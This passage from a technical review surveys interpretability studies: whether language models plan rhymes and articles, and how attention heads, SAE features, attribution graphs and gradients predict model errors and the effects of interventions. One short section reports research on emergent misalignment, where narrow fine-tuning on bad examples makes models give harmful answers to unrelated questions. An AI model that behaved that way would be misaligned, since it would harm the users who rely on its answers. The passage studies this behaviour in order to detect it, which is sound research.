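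Either condition can fail. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" after "is". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the second condition isn't met. Predicting a future word from the activations isn't enough to show planning either. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict later numbers even though the task needs no planning.

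The tests covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used transcoder features. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". If it has already planned to write "accountant", it should write "an" first. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases where the model had correctly written it. Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely where the model had missed it, and multiplying random features did not help. Neither change made much difference to "a", so planning seems to matter mainly when "a", the usual article, is wrong.

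The results for rhyming were more mixed. The researchers generated 985 opening lines and had each model write a second line. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted features for a rhyme from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

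To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply it, still steering towards the new rhyme. If steering had made the model prepare for that rhyme earlier in the line, the model should have found it more often after the steered lines than after the original ones, but it found it about equally often after both. Without steering, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The features therefore changed the last word without making the model prepare for it. Some circuits in the largest model contained features for a specific word just before a short phrase such as "in the night", so it may plan over a few words. The researchers chose the steering strengths by hand, and other strengths might change the rates.

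Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested Anthropic's claim about the newline on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the most direct test, the prompt ended at the newline and the model wrote the whole next line. Jacopin used cross-layer transcoder features to suppress the natural rhyme and inject another word at the newline, and registered the decision criteria before the runs. With one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the intervention was strong enough to make the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. But the line ended in the injected rhyme in 38 samples, against 21 without steering, a difference too small to meet the registered criterion.

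The features might have caused the earlier failure, so Jacopin ran another registered test without a transcoder. It used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from the other poem. The next line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without the change. The activations at the newline differed between the two poems, so they held some information about the last word, but the model did not detectably use it for the rhyme.

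Jacopin describes the claim as "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. The models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the transcoders have many fewer features. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic's researchers found theirs by tracing a particular completion.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, the feature was systematically active on the newline after the first line, when the next rhyme is still to come, but not on the newline after the second. Steering at the first newline also changes Gemma's rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on newlines, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. The two models are close in size, so where a feature is active may be a better guide to where a model plans than its number of parameters.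 Two models are too few to establish this, but anyone with an SAE for a third model could test it by predicting from the feature alone whether steering at the first newline will change the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a position planning-compatible if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It calls a position a causally active planning site only if replacing the activation there substantially redirects the rhyme. Researchers who give an account of how a model rhymes should state which of the two they are claiming.

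### A feature that forecasts misaligned answers

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared SAE features before and after such training. The feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly was one they associated with a toxic persona, and they could use its activity to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

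The feature predicts how a model tends to behave, but not which questions it will answer badly. The most obvious alternative is to ask each model a few dozen test questions and count the harmful answers. The feature adds the most to such a test if it becomes active before harmful answers appear, or if it predicts misalignment on questions unlike those in the test. The researchers could also change the behaviour by steering the feature, which is an advantage over a signal that only correlates with the behaviour.

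### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions of a similar kind without SAEs, and without requiring that the model use what they measured. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data:

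- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could score perfectly using either rule. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. For example, "())(()" has three brackets of each kind, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. A model that only counts brackets accepts this string, while one that checks nesting rejects it.

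The researchers predicted each model's rule from its attention on the familiar kind of string. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, give positions where o(j) < c(j) either more or less attention than the rest. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant strings. None of the 90 one-layer models had such a head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 percent of those with a qualifying head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that rejected most of the test strings, 68 percent had a qualifying head. Most of these models followed the rule only approximately, and just three of the 270 rejected every test string.

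Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other predictors, using models that were not used for fitting. The table gives the AUC for identifying the models that follow nesting.

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that separates the positions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
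| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Weight decay is a training setting that discourages large weights. When earlier models had used the same training settings, predictions based on those settings alone were better than predictions based on the heads. With unfamiliar settings, the settings-based predictions fell almost to chance, while the heads kept some of their predictive value. A test that used only familiar settings would have suggested that interpretability added nothing. The general statistics did slightly better than the heads even though they don't refer to nesting, so prediction did not depend on the researchers' interpretation of the heads.

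In a second experiment, 79 models turned statements into questions. A model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule yields "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which models used this rule, with an AUC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings couldn't have predicted which rule each one used.

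### Does a prediction need causal support?

Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some qualifying heads always favour the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed nesting less after the change, as expected if the heads help to apply the rule. Other qualifying heads switch between the two groups of positions depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads followed nesting more after the change, so the heads had been reducing how often the models followed the rule, even though their presence predicts that a model will follow it. In the question task, removing the relevant heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

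The contrast for brackets appears when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sort heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as in the predictions, removing either type tends to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that switch on familiar strings consistently favour the rule-breaking positions on the test strings, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment shows that a head can predict a rule and still oppose it, but not that the heads behind the original predictions mostly did so.

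Li and colleagues argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal even without causal support. They side with instrumentalists, who see theories as tools for predicting what we observe, over realists, who hold that a good theory should also describe what is really there. They point out that geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without first editing a gene. They also doubt that ablation is a reliable test. Making attention uniform lowered the bracket models' accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on familiar strings but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

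Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, accept only causal evidence of planning, because probes can decode information that a model never uses. For example, the newline in Jacopin's work held information about the last word that had no visible effect on the rhyme.

The two sides are partly defending different claims. Correct predictions on new strings and new models are the right evidence for a claim about outputs, such as "this model will reject badly nested strings". But a claim about mechanism, such as "this model uses this head to reject them", can be false even when every output prediction based on the head is correct. In that case, removing the head to stop the model from checking nesting might make it check more. The claims in SAE-based accounts are usually about mechanism.

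Causal support could also make predictions more reliable outside the tested range. A correlation may hold only in the population that produced it, and the training settings in the bracket study show how suddenly it can fail. If researchers know why a head or feature affects the output, they have some basis for judging where that effect will stop holding. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which parts with causal support predicted errors better than parts without it. But their ablations suggest that causal evidence from familiar inputs may not hold on new ones either, so researchers need to test interventions on new inputs as much as they do output predictions.

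## Predicting the model's errors

Accounts of how a model does something usually describe what happens when it succeeds. In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, the features for Texas lead to the right answer, Austin. On another prompt, the model might not activate the features for the state, might activate those for the wrong state, or might activate the right ones but follow a stronger direct path from the city to a wrong answer. The Dallas graph doesn't show which prompts will cause these failures, so to predict errors, an account must also specify when its mechanism fails.

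Researchers can predict errors without an account of the model by recording which features were active for right and wrong answers and training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's predictions rest on a learned correlation. To derive a prediction from an account, researchers identify an intermediate result that the model needs, check whether it is present, and predict an error if it isn't. The script for the invented agreement account also derives its predictions. A simple way to distinguish the two methods is that a classifier needs examples of errors to learn from, while researchers could derive a prediction before the model had made any.

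### Counterfactual simulation

The clearest derived predictions come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, although they used no SAE. They took previously published accounts, found where Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents the variables in each one, and checked whether those variables still worked on new prompts.

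One of their tasks is indirect-object identification. "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" should continue with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. According to the account, the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copies the name in that position. Huang and colleagues call their method counterfactual simulation. For this task it works as follows:

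1. Using only prompts that the model answers correctly, find the directions in the activations that carry the position. Copying the activation along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer as the account implies.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, such as "Maria and Paul were working at the bank. Paul decided to give a pen to", and note its answer. If the answer is "Maria" and the account is right, the position must be "first".
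3. Take k prompts that the model answers correctly. In each, replace the activation along the position directions with the one from the new prompt.
4. Count how many of these altered prompts now produce their own first name, as the account implies.
5. Divide the count by k. A low score predicts that the answer to the new prompt is wrong.

If the rows of Q are the position directions, h is the activation on the correctly answered prompt and g is the activation on the new one, the replacement in step 3 is

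h′ = (I − QᵀQ)h + QᵀQg

Suppose k is 20. If the model answers with the prompt's first name on 19 of the altered prompts, the score is 0.95 and the model's original answer is probably right. If it does so on only 6, the score is 0.3. The copied position then has little effect in most contexts, so the answer "Maria" probably depended on something outside the account. Using many prompts averages out the effect of everything else in the activations.

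The method needs the model's answer, so it can't be used to predict an error before the model answers. It can also miss an error that the mechanism itself produces. If the model clearly but wrongly represents the position as "second", it will answer "Paul", each altered prompt will yield its own second name, and the score will be high. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer. That version would catch the mistake, but it requires knowing the right position, and anyone who knows that can already tell that "Paul" is wrong.

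### Results on shifted prompts

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, changing the inputs for each in two ways that shouldn't affect the answer but lowered the model's accuracy. The changes included typing errors, a different currency symbol, names of Chinese poets, and options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on 8 of the 10 shifts and raised the average AUC by 13.84 percent over earlier baselines. The table shows one shift per task, all from those eight. The confidence score is based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and its column shows the best of four versions. The dense probe uses the activation at the prompt's last token.

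| Task | Variable in the account | Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence, AUC | Dense probe, AUC | Counterfactual simulation, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the unrepeated person | Position of the name | Chinese poets' names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? | Results of the lower and upper checks | Another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
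| Name a city's country | The country | Examples all from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Position of the chosen option | An extra option stating "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refuse questions about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The biggest difference was on indirect-object identification. On ordinary prompts, the model's confidence predicted its errors well, with an AUC of 0.935. The AUC fell to 0.767 with the Chinese names and to 0.650 when the researchers reworded the prompt as a short story with a question. For cities, they also varied the country that supplied the examples in the prompt. When the examples came from Suriname instead of Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 89 to 72 percent and the AUC of one confidence score fell from 0.933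 to 0.739. The AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

These results depend on how one scores the altered prompts. With the new currency, counting the expected answers gave 0.856, but using the probabilities of the first few tokens gave only 0.624, slightly below the confidence score.

The method gained little on MMLU. On ordinary questions its AUC was 0.785, below the confidence score's 0.810, and with the extra option its AUC was only 0.04 higher. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little the account covers. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and abstract algebra that share only the multiple-choice format. The account describes how the model handles that format, but not how it works out the answer. If the model gets the algebra wrong and then selects its answer in the normal way, the account gives no reason to expect an error.

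A variable can have a strong causal effect on a model's output and still predict its errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found that swapping certain early-layer activations changed the output as expected, but these activations were poor predictors of whether the model's answer was correct. They suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right. To predict errors, an account therefore needs to include the step that fails.

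The accounts were fixed before this test, since they came from earlier papers and the researchers located the variables on ordinary prompts. The paper doesn't report a registration. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) adapts the method to programs written by language models. It uses the same split of problems for Python, C++ and Java, so no problem appears in training in one language and in the test in another.

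Researchers can also predict errors by running a circuit on its own and measuring how strongly it favours the right answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests this with circuits made of connections between model components, not SAE features. It compares ordinary circuits with ones obtained by further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. With equal numbers of connections, the concentrated circuits predicted the original model's errors with a median AUC of 0.894, against 0.645 for the ordinary ones. Ordinary circuits often did better at full size, but with up to 500 times as many connections, which makes the test weaker.

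### Do features that predict wrong answers cause them?

Studies that predict errors from SAE features have mostly relied on learned correlations. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether features predict wrong answers, whether changing the features shifts the model's preference between answers, and whether doing so corrects the mistakes. They used SAEs for two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice datasets.

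The features predict the model's errors. Classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715 on held-out questions. Classifiers using features from the question text reached 0.569. The held-out questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these results don't test the classifiers under distribution shift.

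Randomly chosen features predicted errors almost as well as selected ones. The researchers adapted HalluSAE, another team's method for detecting false answers, which selected 100 features for each classifier by their direct effect on the answer. These classifiers reached an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers built from 100 randomly chosen active features. Information about errors therefore seems to be spread across many features, so a classifier's success is weak evidence that the selected features are specially related to the mistakes.

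Features can also predict errors by tracking the format of the test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each feature depended on the letter of the right answer, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature that ranked above the 80th percentile on at least one of these measures. Of the 711 features that HalluSAE's classifiers used, 679 exceeded this limit in every setting where they were selected.

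This limit is relative, so failing it doesn't prove that a feature is contaminated. If the four measures were independent, 59 percent of features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail in any one setting even if none depended much on format. HalluSAE's failure rate of 95.5 percent is well above that baseline, but less striking than it would be without it.

After further selection, the researchers changed 55 features one at a time on test questions. They set each feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one of three amounts. They compared the effects with those of changing random active features, editing either the question or the options.

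| Measure | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the preference between the right answer and the best wrong one | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers spoiled | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The selected features corrected more answers than the random ones, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But in 41,280 interventions they corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. The researchers tried five changes on each combination of a feature and a prompt, and the 35 corrections came from 14 of these combinations. The larger effect on preferences became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for the size of the edits, except when they edited the options. The effects sometimes changed direction when they reworded the prompt or reordered the answers.

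HalluSAE's features changed preferences far more, by 1.760 on average at the last token, but they corrected 0.332 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.347 percent for random features. A feature can therefore predict errors and strongly affect the output without providing a way to fix them. Before the test, no one had proposed an account of why the models answered wrongly, so these results are evidence against treating predictive features as explanations, but not against any particular explanation.

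### The shape of an attribution graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of errors in how features connect instead of in individual features. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step, replaced its feed-forward layers with transcoders, and built an attribution graph at the end of each step. They summarised each graph with numbers such as how many features it contains, how active they are and how densely they connect. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

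The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems from GSM8K. The researchers kept only the steps up to the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct. The table gives the AUC for classifiers trained on one kind of problem and tested on each kind. The best baseline for Boolean problems was the probability of the most likely token, and for the others it was a score computed from all the output values.

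| Training problems | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The graph-based classifier beat every baseline on the kind of problem it was trained on, but transferred badly to other kinds. There, five of the six results fell below the best baseline, and two were below chance. Training on all three kinds restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error if it has examples of each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different tasks. A classifier that had found a general sign of a broken computation should have transferred better.

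A high AUC can also be misleading because errors are so rare in these data. Only 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 120 in 10,000. To catch 95 percent of these errors, the classifier would also flag 37 percent of the correct steps. For every 10,000 steps, it would flag nearly 3,800, of which 114 would be errors.

Dense probes scored between 0.53 and 0.56, close to chance. This may be partly because the Boolean data contained only about 250 errors, while a probe has to learn 4,096 weights. The graph summaries contain far fewer numbers. They also include the probability of the most likely token, so part of their success may come from the model's confidence. Removing the measures of connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measures of node influence and activation lowered it to 0.883. The name "structural fingerprint"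 therefore overstates the role of the graph's shape.

These scores come from graphs built after the model had written the step. Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict errors before the model wrote the step, using graphs built at the end of the previous one. These earlier graphs gave an AUC of 0.687 for Boolean problems, 0.860 for arithmetic and 0.703 for GSM8K, so they already contain some information about the coming error.

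To test whether the graphs identified causes, the researchers tried to correct two arithmetic mistakes. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model had worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other example, amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the model's handling of a minus sign.

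Two selected successes don't show how often this works, and the paper gives no success rate or comparison with other features. Suppressing a multiplication feature might also stop the model from multiplying when it should. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier learns statistical correlations and doesn't check, for instance, whether an addition feature is active when the model needs to add. They had no account of the model's arithmetic from which to derive its errors.

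*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers had deeper attribution graphs that drew more evenly on the evidence. This difference, like those Zhao and colleagues found, could help to detect errors without explaining them.

### Images and robots

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predicted when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would misclassify a picture. They trained an SAE on CLIP's activations, trained a classifier on the SAE's features, and then adjusted both using labelled failures. Their best baseline was SuperMentor, an existing failure predictor.

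| Method | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-100, AUC | ImageNet, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE adjusted using failures | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| SAE not adjusted using failures | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| Raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

SAE features did better than raw activations, but they beat SuperMentor only after the adjustment. The improvement therefore came largely from training the SAE with information about failures. The test images were new, and many were blurred, noisy or deliberately altered to fool CLIP. The training images contained the same kinds of damage, so the test didn't show how well the method works on unfamiliar kinds.

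Ma and colleagues interpreted the features after training. Of the 1,000 most frequently active features, 703 were specific to a class of object when CLIP was right, compared with 586 when it misclassified an undamaged image. In one example, suppressing features for "automobile" corrected CLIP's answer to "truck". Researchers could test explanations based on this example and the feature counts, but nobody had specified one beforehand.

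In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tried to predict the failures of OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. They recorded 500 attempts at ten household tasks and held out 95 of them. Classifiers using SAE features predicted failure with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for raw activations. Predictions are most useful while the robot can still recover, so they restarted the simulation from various moments to estimate when recovery became impossible. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping uncertainty intervals.

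A predictor given only the robot's task might do nearly as well. Success rates ranged from 12 percent for putting two coffee pots on a stove to 80 percent for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 attempts by the success rates of their tasks gives an AUC of about 0.70. This figure isn't directly comparable with the classifiers' results, because it uses the whole dataset and the rates come from the same attempts. But the camera image usually reveals the task, so much of the classifiers' performance could come from identifying the task.

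The same problem affects individual features. Of the 30 attempts where one feature was most active, 29 failed, but all 30 were at the coffee-pot task, where about 26 failures would be normal. The evidence for another feature is more persuasive because its 29 failures span four tasks. Rogers and colleagues consider such features markers of failure rather than causes.

The held-out attempts were at the same tasks as the training attempts, so this didn't test prediction under distribution shift. The SAE's training data also included activations from the held-out attempts, but not their success or failure labels. The researchers described the features only after finding that they were associated with the outcome.

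### Deriving errors from SAE features

Researchers could adapt counterfactual simulation to SAE or transcoder features. For the Dallas account, they would fix the list of state features in advance and collect prompts that the model answers correctly. They would then give the model a new prompt about Oakland, note its answer, and patch the state features from that prompt into the collected prompts. If the patched prompts didn't produce the answer the model gave about Oakland, they would predict that this answer was wrong.

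A good test would use shifted prompts, repeat the procedure with random features of similar activity, and include directions located by Huang and colleagues' method. An SAE learns its features without information about the task, so they may capture the state less completely than directions chosen to capture it. If the located directions predicted the errors and the features did not, the general account could still be right, with the dictionary too poor to test it.

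## Predicting what an intervention will do

An account of which features a model uses also implies what will happen when someone changes them. In the invented agreement account, for example, the model continues "The key to the old cabinets" with "is" because the singular-subject feature outweighs the plural-noun feature by 3 to 2.5. Ablating the singular-subject feature should lower the log-probability of "is" relative to "are" by 3, from 0.5 to −2.5. Ablating the plural-noun feature instead should raise it by 2.5.

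Each of these predictions has a sign and a size. A complete prediction would also cover side effects, such as whether the ablation changes words unrelated to agreement, and state the prompts and strengths to which it applies. For example, with seven words between subject and verb, the same ablation should have only half the effect, because the subject's push is 1.5 at that distance in the account. Doubling the feature's activation on the original sentence should add 3 to the lead of "is", if the model's response stays proportional.

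### Why activations alone don't fix an effect

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then intervene on them. Guo and colleagues, whose "Turkish" example appeared in the first section, prove that such observations generally can't determine what the intervention will do. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1. Both of these functions fit the data perfectly:

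F(x₁, x₂) = x₁

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₂

Adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by 0 under the first function and by 10 under the second. If the 10 were −10, the output would fall. Since x₂ never varied across the prompts, no correlation, rank test or probe computed from them can determine even the sign of the effect.

More prompts help only if they vary the activation in the direction of the edit. Guo and colleagues compared prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, which left at most eleven prompts in each test group. The activations from eleven prompts can vary in at most ten independent directions, and nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

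Anyone who can open the model can get past this limit by computing the gradient ∇F, which gives the output's response to a small change in any direction, including directions that no prompt has explored. The first-order estimate of an intervention's effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the activation on a prompt, Δ(H) is the edit, F is the output (here the log-probability of the answer) and E is the average over prompts. Ablating a feature with activation z and direction d subtracts zd from H, so Δ(H) = −zd. If z is 4 and F rises by 0.5 for each unit along d, the estimated change in F is −2. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for all the features.

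Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a forecast from a linear probe, which fits the output to the feature's direction at the last token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average edit gives its predicted change. The difference between the two forecasts splits exactly into three terms:

probe forecast − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

| Term | Where the mismatch comes from | Small example |
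|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The probe fits one slope across prompts, while the estimate averages the slopes at each prompt. | The output is h³ and the prompts have h = −1, 0 and 1. The fitted slope is 1, but the average gradient is 2. |
| Omitted-variable term | The probe's score varies together with something that the edit leaves alone. | Two numbers are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first predicts a change of 1 per unit, but editing the first does nothing. |
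| Edit–gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. | On half the prompts z is 4 and the slope is 0. On the others z is 0 and the slope is 1. The averages suggest that ablation lowers the output by 2 × 0.5 = 1, but its first-order effect is 0. |

The covariance is zero when researchers steer by a fixed amount, because the edit is then the same on every prompt. The omitted-variable term includes edits at tokens the probe doesn't read. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the ablations had an appreciable first-order effect even though the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these ablations involved features that were never active at the last token.

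### How well gradients predicted the results

Guo and colleagues used one SAE for each of four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested the forecasts on 1,755 others. The table shows how often each forecast had the right sign when they ablated a single feature.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
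|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures look worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues left out ablations that had no effect and counted any forecast of zero as wrong, and the probe often forecast zero. The figures therefore don't show that a probe reliably predicts the wrong direction. The gradient's errors were also smaller on average than the probe's in all four models.

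Gradients predicted the effects of small steering edits almost perfectly, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect of 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. This was almost guaranteed, because a gradient is defined as the effect of a very small change. Larger edits are a better test. Gradients still predicted the right sign for nearly all features when the edit matched the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength, most predictions were off by more than half their own size. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they combined gradients from ten points between the old and new activations.

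The single-feature ablations and the small steering edits were prespecified. Guo and colleagues added the larger steering edits after seeing their aggregate results, though before running them. They also added two comparisons of how to choose features:

- In an exploratory ranking, the gradient picked out the candidate with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 cases. The importance score used to find the candidates did so in three cases and the probe's slope in one.
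- They used training prompts to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe on every task in every model. They also beat the importance score in three models, but not in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues fixed this comparison after the aggregate results and before running it.

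The prompts were held out only in the sense that they played no part in choosing the features. Each ablation forecast used the gradient on the test prompt itself, so it relied on the model's computation for that prompt.

As with the "Turkish" example, these forecasts used no labels, so their accuracy is not evidence for the labels. To test a label, a researcher has to predict the sign and size of the intervention's effect from the label's wording before computing any gradients. The gradient-based forecast could then serve as a strong baseline for comparison. It could also be a quick first check on thousands of label-based predictions.

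### Removing features that a person judged irrelevant

SHIFT, an early method, came closer to testing labels. In 2024, Marks and colleagues applied it to the professor-or-nurse classifier from the first section, which relied mostly on gender. They found the classifier's circuit, had a person judge which of its features were irrelevant to profession, and ablated those features. If the person judged correctly, the edited classifier's predictions should depend less on gender and more on profession when tested on balanced data, where the two are unrelated.

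| Classifier | Answers match profession | Answers match gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features removed by measured effect | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Neurons removed by measured effect | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50 percent of the time, so SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender. The methods in the last two rows used the balanced data to find the features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT had no access to those data, yet it predicted profession as well as the method that chose features by measured effect, and did 13.1 points better in the worst group. The person's reading of the features evidently gave useful information about what those features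 did in the classifier.

The prediction was coarse because it gave the direction of the change but not its size. Gender is also an easy concept to recognise in a feature's examples. A stricter test would specify a minimum accuracy for the worst group and repeat the ablation after shuffling the labels among the circuit's features.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reuses SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts and reports better results than with a general-purpose SAE. Marks and colleagues had relied on a person's judgement to choose the features, but this paper chooses them by their measured effect on balanced data, trying between 1 and 200 of them. The labels played no part in the improvement, so it is evidence about the specialised features.

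### Forecasting side effects

Steering a feature can disturb others, and it can push the output in different directions on different prompts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast both problems from statistics available before any steering. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things:

- Stability is the average similarity between a feature's effect on the output in one passage and its average effect over all passages. It is 1 if the effects always lie along the same line.
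- Collateral change is the number of features in a later layer whose activation moves by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output.

The statistics included how close a feature's direction is to other directions, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction feeds directly into the output. These can be expected to help because, to first order, adding a direction d changes a later feature by the dot product of d and that feature's gradient, so a direction that overlaps with many others should disturb more of them.

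Duan fitted a forecast on some of the features and used it to rank the others, then steered the features with the best and worst forecasts on new passages. Duan had decided in advance to call the result strong if the two groups differed significantly on both measures, partial if they differed on one, and weak if they differed on neither. The table shows the main comparison for each model, with significant differences in bold.

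| Model | Stability, best against worst forecasts | Collateral change, best against worst forecasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **0.610 against 0.538** | **3.486 against 4.010** | strong |
| Pythia-70M | **0.879 against 0.803** | 0.682 against 0.707 | partial |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 against 0.214 | **0.433 against 0.450** | partial |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 against 0.212 | **0.209 against 0.281** | partial |

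Features with good forecasts caused 26 percent less collateral change in Llama, the clearest result, but only 4 percent less in Gemma. In GPT-2, the difference was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Pythia, the features with good forecasts also had larger effects, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. Each group contained only 25 to 32 features.

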